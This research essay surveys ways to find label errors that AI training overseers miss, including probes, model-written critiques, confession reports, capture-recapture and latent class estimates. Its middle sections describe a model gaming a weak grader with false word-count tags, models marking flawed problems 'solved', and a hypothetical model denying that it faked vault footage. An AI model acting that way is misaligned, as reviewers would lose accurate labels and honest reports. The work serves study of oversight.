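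A probe that passes a test on correct labels can still fail on other conversations. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes on the same model were both perfectly accurate on conversations with an ally, but on conversations with a rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The quirky-model probes faced the same ambiguity, since Alice's correct answers were also the answers the model was about to give. They mostly tracked the truth anyway, and the choice of layer may explain the difference. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Jayabahu's probes trained only on allies also ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers, and reversed the ranking only at later layers. A model may therefore compute the true answer first and then convert it into the answer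 that training rewards.

Choosing a very early layer doesn't work either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. So developers can't find the right layer just by testing a probe on the kind of data it was trained on.

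Some evidence suggests that models represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to recognize true statements and another to separate false claims that people believed in some historical era from false claims they didn't. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. A probe could therefore in principle track truth without popular belief, or the reverse, although the paper warns that its truth probe might be measuring how plausible a statement sounds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises a similar concern that truth probes capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. If so, they would be least reliable on the errors that almost everyone makes.

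The closest test with natural label errors is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which used CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single internal feature matched the vote more often than a probe using many features, and both matched it considerably more often than logistic regression. One explanation is that a classifier with only one feature has limited capacity to learn the labelers' habits. However, 25% is well above the 13% disagreement rate reported earlier for the dataset, so the vote was probably wrong on some of these sentences too.

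The most direct remedy is to train the probe on some items where a more reliable process, such as expert review, has shown the labelers were wrong. Training on these items penalizes a probe that tracks the original labelers. But if the model also represents what the reviewers would say, the probe could learn that instead, and would then repeat the mistakes the reviewers miss.

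## Explanations of errors written by models

A probe gives reviewers a score but no reason to believe it. Developers can instead ask a model whether a label or answer is wrong and why, and have a person judge the explanation. A good explanation lets the labeler recognize an error that previously only the model could detect.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from programming. A function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it tested whether the file's path started with those characters. A model pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw but, once told about it, can quickly confirm that "/safedir2" starts with "/safedir".

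The method works only if checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. It also needs a competent judge, because models can produce an argument for almost any label, as Zuo and colleagues found. In VariErr, people used explanations to reconsider their own labels, whereas a model's explanation may contain something the labeler didn't know.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that people can recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but not explain it, and that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they can't match it.

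Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much of what a model can detect also appears in its explanations. They trained each model to summarize one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques, which are short explanations of what is wrong. They then compared three figures:

- G is the average quality of the model's answers.
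- D is the quality when the model writes several answers and picks the one it rates least likely to be flawed.
- C is the quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious the critiques are, and the answer with the least serious critique wins.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly (G). Choosing between two answers with its own ratings raises this to 75% (D), and choosing with its critiques raises it to 70% (C). The generator-discriminator gap (D − G) is then 15 percentage points, the generator-critique gap (C − G) is 10, and the critique-discriminator gap (D − C) is 5. The critique-discriminator gap roughly measures what the model can detect but can't explain to a person.

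The critique-discriminator gap was positive on summaries and stayed about the same as models grew. It was also positive on logic puzzles, but negative on addition and reading comprehension, where critiques did better than the model's own ratings. On most of the tasks that a program could score, the gap may have decreased with model size, but on reading comprehension it increased. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it isn't clear whether developers can close the critique-discriminator gap in general. They used GPT-3-style models, so the trends may not hold for current ones.

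The gap is also an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model might guess from the writing style that a summary came from a careless labeler, and so rate it poorly without noticing a specific flaw. Conversely, a model can offer critiques it has little confidence in and let the person reject the bad ones, which raises C but not D.

Model-written critiques helped people even though they left some flaws unexplained. Labelers who saw eight critiques of each summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. To check that these flaws were real, Saunders and colleagues had some labelers write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers', so the extra critiques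 weren't mostly false alarms.

Recent models sometimes explain a flaw and still report that nothing is wrong. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, the supplied numbers implied that the end of a beam lifts off its bed, but a gauge reading showed it moving down. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". A program that read only the status would have missed the error, even though the explanation described it.

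Yang and Wang then changed the form so that a model could answer "flawed" and had to name the defect and give a reason. With the new form, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9. It had stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 earlier misses, so the new form probably led it to check the problems more carefully as well as report the flaws it found. It also solved fewer of the matching valid problems (19 instead of 24) and wrongly rejected two. Because the form both changed the status label and required a reason, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

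### OpenAI's code critic

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code. Given a programming question and an answer, it quoted the parts of the code that looked wrong and explained each problem.

To get training examples with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had access to a critic and tried to create bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They described each bug, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had pointed it out. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well under it.

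The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model not trained to write critiques would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many inserted bugs.

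Both test sets contained only bugs that someone knew about, because a contractor had inserted or already caught each one. The results therefore show that the critic can find errors a second reviewer would miss, but they don't measure how often it finds errors that everyone would miss.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of its quality score and a bonus for each problem it raised.

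Contractors who edited the critic's draft produced critiques about as comprehensive as the critic's and more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors. The edited critiques contained fewer invented problems than the critic's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for the critic's own. Contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added new ones.

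The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from real errors that the first contractor missed. But these answers had no gold labels, so the critiques may also have led some contractors to reject a correct rating.

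An experiment with gold labels was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had needed many attempts to produce wrong solutions that people found hard to tell from right ones, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in one attempt.

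### Later critics and their false alarms

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which can read a whole code repository and run programs. This helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making if

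P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. For example, suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct.

This rule suits busy programmers, but it could remove the objections that matter most for finding labelers' mistakes, such as one that is probably right but takes an expert two hours to check. Trębacz and colleagues recommend different settings for checking a model's work during training, where they consider excess alarms acceptable.

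At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough guide to precision, since an author may accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. The rate was 53% for human-written code and 46% for code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code, especially with a small computation budget. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so shared errors could explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of code may also differ in other ways.

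Other evidence suggests that models have trouble finding their own mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, found that even some of the strongest critics did worse on their own reasoning than on other models'. A different model may help as a critic, even if it is smaller. In *DeepCritic* (2025), a specially trained model with 7 billion parameters helped one with 72 billion correct its mathematics.

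False alarms become a bigger problem as the real errors are fixed. The developers of storaged (2026), a set of open-source tools for managing disks, had a language model review their code repeatedly. Each review stopped after some number of issues, and when the developers fixed those and ran it again, it reported new ones. By the last round, the model found almost no real bugs, and false alarms and trivial complaints seemed to outnumber them. This could mean that the code was nearly free of errors, or that the model couldn't detect the ones that remained.

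### Explanations that mislead reviewers

A reviewer who can't check an explanation has to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes mislabeled an answer after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented. Later studies measured this effect by separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, where it was right only 60.5% of the time.

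People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But on the sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people without help. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped people less when the assistant was right, but didn't harm their performance when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed another group.

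In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers with an explanation for each. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed as many as three, in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage people from simply accepting the model's first choice.

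| Study | What people saw | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two answers with explanations | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three answers with explanations | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |

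The last result is the most worrying because it comes from 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with help), so an average would have hidden this drop. When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one, doing so only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies. The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups of people might explain part of the drop.

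Help from a model can be worthwhile overall even when some of its advice is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases followed some of an assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and that the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they checked, so its advice had more chances to correct a reviewer's error than to cause one.

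Explanations may help people less as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with people who had become better at checking facts, the quotations no longer helped. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made these people less accurate than they were without help.

The main danger in label checking is that a wrong explanation replaces a correct label with the model's own mistake. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions when people worked unassisted, but on only about 7% when they had Sonnet's explanations. The resulting wrong labels would often be shared errors, which a later comparison with the same model wouldn't reveal. If a model instead argued for an answer it could tell was wrong, and people accepted it, the label would be a detectable and predictable error, the kind that rewards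 a model for simulating the labeler. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

### Confessions

A model can also explain what is wrong with its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers and then writes a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

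OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

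*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weak model that was bad at counting graded the result. During training, the writer learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, so the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same weak model also graded the writer's confessions, but these became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly every failure. Once the writer confessed that a sentence had the wrong number of words, even the weak grader could confirm it.

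This is good evidence that a grader can reward honest explanations of errors it wouldn't find by itself. But the confession's grader is also a labeler, and a model can learn to simulate it. The grader has no gold labels during this training, so it rewards confessions it finds convincing, whether or not they are true.

Suppose the grader accepts an honest confession with probability v and a denial with probability d. A model that simulates the grader gives whichever response is more likely to be accepted. In the letter experiment, v was probably close to 1, so an honest model and a simulator would both have confessed. In the vault story, a grader who saw a convincing picture of the diamond might not believe a model that admitted faking the footage. If v were 30% and d were 90%, the simulator would deny faking it, and its denial would be accepted three times as often as the honest model's confession.

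The confession results therefore don't establish which of the two policies the model learned. Cases where the grader disbelieves true confessions would favor the simulator, as predictable label errors do. Barak and colleagues expect serious and intentional misbehavior to be easier to prove, because the model can show how it cheated. That is plausible for a rigged software test, where the grader can inspect the code, but less plausible when the grader can't understand the evidence.

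Confessions also depend on the model detecting its mistake. OpenAI found that the model usually failed to confess because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't detected its error. Confessions might be most useful for label errors if developers asked the model whether its answer was its own best guess or a prediction of what the labeler would say. OpenAI tested other kinds of failure, so it isn't known how well this would work. Developers also have to know what to ask, because, as Barak and colleagues note, a model might answer their questions honestly and still leave out a problem nobody asked about.

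### Which errors explanations can expose

Explanations should work best on slips. If a tired labeler marked "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as false, they will recognize the mistake as soon as a model points it out. Misconceptions are harder to correct, because someone who rejects the claim about vitamin D and fractures may also reject the explanation unless it includes evidence they trust.

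Suppose that in the 1,000-label example the model writes a correct explanation for each of the 70 errors it can detect. Reviewers accept 28 of the 30 explanations for slips but only 20 of the 40 for predictable errors. They correct those 48 labels, which leaves 52 of the original 100 errors. An honest reporter now matches 978 labels, and a simulator that has learned which corrections the reviewers accept matches 998. The explanations have cut the simulator's lead from 40 labels to 20, but it still benefits from the 20 predictable errors that the reviewers didn't correct.

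Training the model on the reviewers' verdicts could then make things worse. The model would earn no reward for the 22 correct explanations they rejected, and if each rejection were penalized, it would learn to stop writing them. The reviewers would see fewer objections they disagree with and might conclude that the labels had improved. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work, which is that a model that learns by imitating people's critiques is unlikely to write one that no labeler would have written.

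Inserting known bugs reduces this problem because the person who inserted a bug will recognize a correct explanation of it, so the bugs in effect provide gold labels for the critic. But McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic trained this way also gets no practice at explaining errors that people couldn't have devised.

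An error shared by the model and the labeler stays hidden unless writing the explanation changes the model's judgment, which can happen. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifiers and critics were separate models, so this doesn't prove that writing a critique changed a model's judgment, but it does show that a written critique can find errors that a quick verdict misses. If the model still shares the error after writing its explanation, the explanation will support the wrong label and give the reviewer one more reason to keep it.

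Some errors may remain invisible to the labeler even if the model can detect them. The evidence might be spread over thousands of lines of code, or the model might be unable to explain it in terms the labeler could check. These errors would look the same as correct labels in a log of explanations, so developers can't work out how many remain by counting the explanations reviewers accept.

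## Estimating the errors that nobody flags

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake, including the ones they never catch. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. Software engineers borrowed the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

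### What the overlap implies

The same method works with label errors. Suppose a model and a team of reviewers separately check a dataset. The model finds 80 wrong labels, the reviewers find 60, and 40 are on both lists, so together they have found 100. The model found 40 of the reviewers' 60 errors, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120, and both missed about 20.

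If the dataset also contains 80 errors that neither the model nor the reviewers can recognize, the lists don't change, so the estimate is still 120, but the dataset has 200 errors. The method can count missed errors only if the model or the reviewers could have found them.

The estimate assumes that the model is as likely to find an error the reviewers missed as one they found. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, describe departures from this assumption with a number ξ. Here ξ is the model's odds of finding an error that the reviewers missed, divided by its odds of finding one that they found. The number of errors missed by both is then

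(model only × reviewers only) / (ξ × both) = (40 × 20) / (ξ × 40) = 20 / ξ.

| ξ | Errors missed by both | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 |

All four rows fit the two lists equally well. If the model and the reviewers have complementary strengths, ξ is above 1 and the total is closer to 100. But an error that is obvious to one checker is usually easier for the other to find too, which puts ξ below 1 and makes 120 an underestimate.

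The estimate can be too low even if every error has a reasonable chance of detection. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, which the model and the reviewers each find 80% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which the model finds 40% of the time and the reviewers 20%. On average the model finds 80 errors, the reviewers find 60, and 40 are on both lists, as before, but the total is 150. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, shows that when some animals are harder to catch than others, the catches don't determine the size of the population, even if every animal can be caught. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, find that with enough data, one standard estimate of the undetected share approaches a lower bound on that share.

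Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

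### Adding more checkers

With a third checker, developers can test part of the assumption by seeing whether the model and the reviewers tend to find the same errors among those the third checker found. They still have to assume that the association is equally strong among the errors the third checker missed. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the general form of this assumption, for any number of lists, places no restrictions on the observed data, so no pattern of overlap could show that it is false.

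Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of assumption. They estimated how many civilians died in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999, using four lists that together contained 4,400 deaths. Three lists came from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 deaths and Human Rights Watch's had 685, with 108 on both. If those two lists were independent, the estimated total would be 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,700. Under the standard assumption for four lists, the estimate was about 16,900, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,300 to 28,600.

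They preferred the lower figure because the two organizations had interviewed people in similar regions and neither had tried to include or avoid the other's witnesses. This argument is reasonable, but it comes from the history of the interviews, not from the lists. Even a moderate departure from independence (ξ = 0.7) would raise the estimate to about 12,900. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify any such assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

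The overlap between the label errors that fallible checkers flag bounds the number of invisible errors only under assumptions that can't be tested from the overlap. Using several language models as checkers doesn't avoid this problem, because their errors are often correlated.

### Inferring the truth from agreement

Capture-recapture starts from confirmed errors, while a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed in 1979 uses the labels themselves to estimate which are right. Many later systems for combining crowd workers' labels build on it.

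The Dawid-Skene model treats each item's true label as unknown and gives each labeler a table of error rates, with one row for each true class. A computer usually estimates the labels and error rates by repeating two steps, which Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan describe in *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*. It first estimates each labeler's accuracy from the current guesses about the true labels, which can start as a majority vote. It then uses those accuracies to update the guesses, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

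The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose one labeler is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and both answers are equally common. If the first labeler answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the odds in favor of "yes" are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4, so "yes" has a probability of 80%.

In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues extended the model to allow for some items being harder than others. They asked 20 crowd workers to judge whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. Their method matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs, while a majority vote matched them on 71.9%. So agreement among labelers contains useful information about who is right.

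The model assumes that labelers' errors are independent once the true label is known. If two labelers agree more often than chance, it therefore counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate, even if they share a misconception.

Suppose three labelers answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer yes. On 10% of the questions, a shared misconception leads all three to the wrong answer, as often to a wrong yes as to a wrong no. On the rest, each labeler independently makes a mistake 10% of the time.

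| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeler | 81% | 91% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 13.3% | 0.1% |

The estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of answers, so nothing in the data would look odd. The shared errors go uncounted, and they also make the labelers look more accurate than they are on the other questions.

Accounting for item difficulty doesn't solve this. In Whitehill and colleagues' model, a competent labeler's chance of being right falls toward 50% as an item gets harder, so hard items should produce disagreement. Ruvolo and colleagues point out that on some tricky items, a moderately skilled labeler does worse than someone who guesses. Their model can represent such items, but it has to identify them from differences between labelers. In the vault story, the hacked camera's footage would mislead every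 labeler who watched it, so the model would have no differences to learn from.

### Correlated errors in medical tests

Medical statisticians use the same approach, which they call latent class analysis, to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when they have no gold standard. Occasionally a gold standard exists, and they can check the estimates against it.

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) applies the method to three hearing tests that 666 people had taken. The analysis estimated that 54% of them had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42%. It also greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. For example, it estimated that the first test missed 16% of impaired people and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, when the real rates were 34% and 40%.

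The model was far off even for people whose three test results agreed. All three tests were negative for 162 people. The model gave each of them a 0.85% probability of impaired hearing, which implies one or two cases in the group, but 38 of them had impaired hearing. Among the 207 people who tested positive on all three, the model estimated that 99% had impaired hearing, but 63% did.

With three tests, this failure cannot be detected from the results. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the share of people with the condition and two error rates for each test. It can therefore fit the data exactly, and Pepe and Janes stress that nobody can check the independence assumption from such data. The equations also have a second solution, in which every positive is really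 a negative. Statisticians exclude it by assuming that the tests are better than guessing.

With only two labelers, the data give three numbers for five unknowns. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how statisticians tried to get around this for 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They assumed error rates were the same for both crimes, which gave them enough equations. They estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

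Spencer also explains why the estimates tend to be optimistic. The model divides cases into whatever two groups best account for the agreement between tests. Under fairly general conditions, no other division, including the true one, would give the tests lower error rates. In one of Spencer's examples, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different ways, and researchers checked the answers against official records. When asked whether they had ever received a D or an F, 26.2% of those who had received one didn't report it. The model's estimate of that rate was 2.1%. People who forget or hide a bad grade probably do so however the question is worded, so their wrong answers agree with each other and the model doesn't count them as errors.

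Using more tests might expose the problem, since four tests supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined this in 504,000 simulated datasets, each with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence, then used standard checks to look for signs that the assumption was wrong.

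The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74% of the datasets but usually flagged the wrong tests. It flagged the two correlated tests 12% of the time and the two uncorrelated ones 65% of the time. The model typically adjusted its estimates to explain the pair that agreed most, which made the other pair look strange. The checks worked properly mainly when the uncorrelated tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

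A larger sample didn't improve the estimates either. The 95% intervals for the correlated tests' ability to detect the disease contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and this fell to about 5% in the datasets with 5,000 patients because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Statisticians can also build models that allow for correlation, but they have to choose what kind of correlation to assume. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that the wrong choice biases the results, and that data from only a few tests may not be enough to tell the choices apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling them apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

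According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that tests err independently is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. For the same reason, developers who have several labels per item will usually do better by using the Dawid-Skene model than by trusting one labeler. But they shouldn't use it to estimate how often all the labelers are wrong on the same item.

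### What repeated labels can separate

Repeated labels are more useful for sorting the errors that labelers don't share. In Chew and colleagues' framework, a response depends on four quantities:

response = true answer (item) + difficulty (item) + habit (labeler) + noise (occasion)

If the same labeler judges an item twice and gives different answers, something about the occasion must have caused the change. A labeler's habits explain consistent disagreement with other labelers across many items. In the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analyzed, departures from the consensus varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), less between labelers (0.30) and least between rounds of labeling (0.22).

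If something about an item pushes every labeler toward the same wrong answer, repeated labels reveal only the combined effect of the true answer and that push, because both belong to the item. More labelers or more rounds would just measure the combination more precisely.

In this part of their analysis, Chew and colleagues define an error as a departure from the consensus. That definition is workable for studying disagreement, but it can reverse the verdict when labelers share an error. If three of four labelers reject the true claim about vitamin D and fractures, the fourth counts as wrong, and if all four reject it, nobody does.

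They also warn that two labelers may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, such as relying too much on whether two sentences share words, or because they learned from the same guidelines. They recommend having more labelers judge the same items repeatedly and recording the labelers' backgrounds. This could reveal a misconception common among, say, labelers without medical training, as long as some of the labelers have that training.

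### Gold labels for a random sample

Estimating shared errors requires evidence that the original checkers didn't have. The simplest approach is to relabel a random sample of the unflagged items using a more reliable process. Unlike capture-recapture, this doesn't require the original checkers to be independent.

Suppose the gold process finds no errors in n sampled labels. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, or about 1% for n = 300.

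Suppose the dataset in the capture-recapture example has 10,000 labels, 9,900 of them unflagged. If 20 of the unflagged labels are wrong, a sample of 300 of them will contain no errors about 55% of the time. If 100 are wrong, that falls to about 5%. A clean sample would therefore favor 20 errors over 100 by about eleven to one, whereas the two lists provide no evidence either way.

Establishing a very low error rate takes many more gold labels. To show that the rate is below the 1 in 10,000 that Christiano and colleagues discuss, developers would have to check about 30,000 labels against gold labels and find no errors. Their target of one confident mistake in a billion would require about three billion checks. Developers could argue for a rate that low only from how they produced the labels.

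A small gold sample can also correct the estimates based on agreement. In later work by Albert and Dodd, summarized by NIH, the US medical research agency, having true results for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed kind of correlation. The hearing data suggest why. If researchers had given the gold-standard test to a random 20 of the 162 people with three negative results, they would have expected to find four or five with impaired hearing, and the chance of finding none was below 1%. The latent class model predicted only about one such person in 118, so the sample would very likely have revealed its error.

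These estimates depend on the gold process being right. If experts catch only half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper bound at about 2% instead of 1%. If they share the labelers' misconception, the sample provides no bound on that kind of error, and it's impossible to tell from their answers which case applies. Experts who see the existing label first may also tend to accept it. Where possible, the gold process should use different evidence, such as the clean image behind the speckled 5, instead of a better-qualified person looking at the same picture.

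The bound also applies only to the population that developers sampled. Invisible errors are probably more common among items that experts can't check easily, which developers may be tempted to leave out. In reinforcement learning, what labelers see also changes as the model changes, so a bound from the start of training may not hold at the end.

### Later outcomes and formal proofs

Later events sometimes reveal the correct label. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and surgery shows whether a shadow on a scan was a tumor. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgment of the original evidence, so they can expose a mistake that every expert made.

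However, the decision that follows a label often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank that lends only to applicants labeled "safe" will learn which of them default, but not which "risky" applicants would have repaid, so wrong "risky" labels stay hidden however long it waits. Outcomes can also be ambiguous or arrive too late to help with training. In the vault story, the owner might discover a fake diamond when trying to sell it, but a good enough fake could also fool the buyer.

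For mathematics and some software, a formal proof can establish correctness. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, so it catches almost all errors in the reasoning. But the formal statement may not be what people meant. The earlier program, for example, gets the median wrong for some lists. If the person who wrote its specification misunderstood the median in the same way, a correct proof would show that the program meets its specification, and the label "correct" would still be wrong.

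Proofs also cover an unrepresentative sample of items. If developers can formalize a tenth of their math problems, the error rate on that tenth may be a poor estimate of the rate for the rest, which are probably vaguer or harder to state.

### Planted errors

Developers can also insert errors themselves and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 60 natural errors and 40 of 50 planted ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 60 / 0.8 = 75 natural errors in total.

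Developers can also use planted errors to measure ξ, which capture-recapture otherwise has to assume, because they know which planted errors both checkers missed. Suppose they plant 100 errors. The model and the reviewers both find 40, the model alone finds 20, the reviewers alone find 15, and neither finds the other 25. The odds that the model finds an error are 20 to 25 when the reviewers missed it and 40 to 15 when they found it, so ξ, the ratio of the first odds to the second, is 0.3. Using that value for the natural errors in the first example raises the estimate of missed errors from 20 to about 67 (20 / 0.3) and the estimated total from 120 to about 167.

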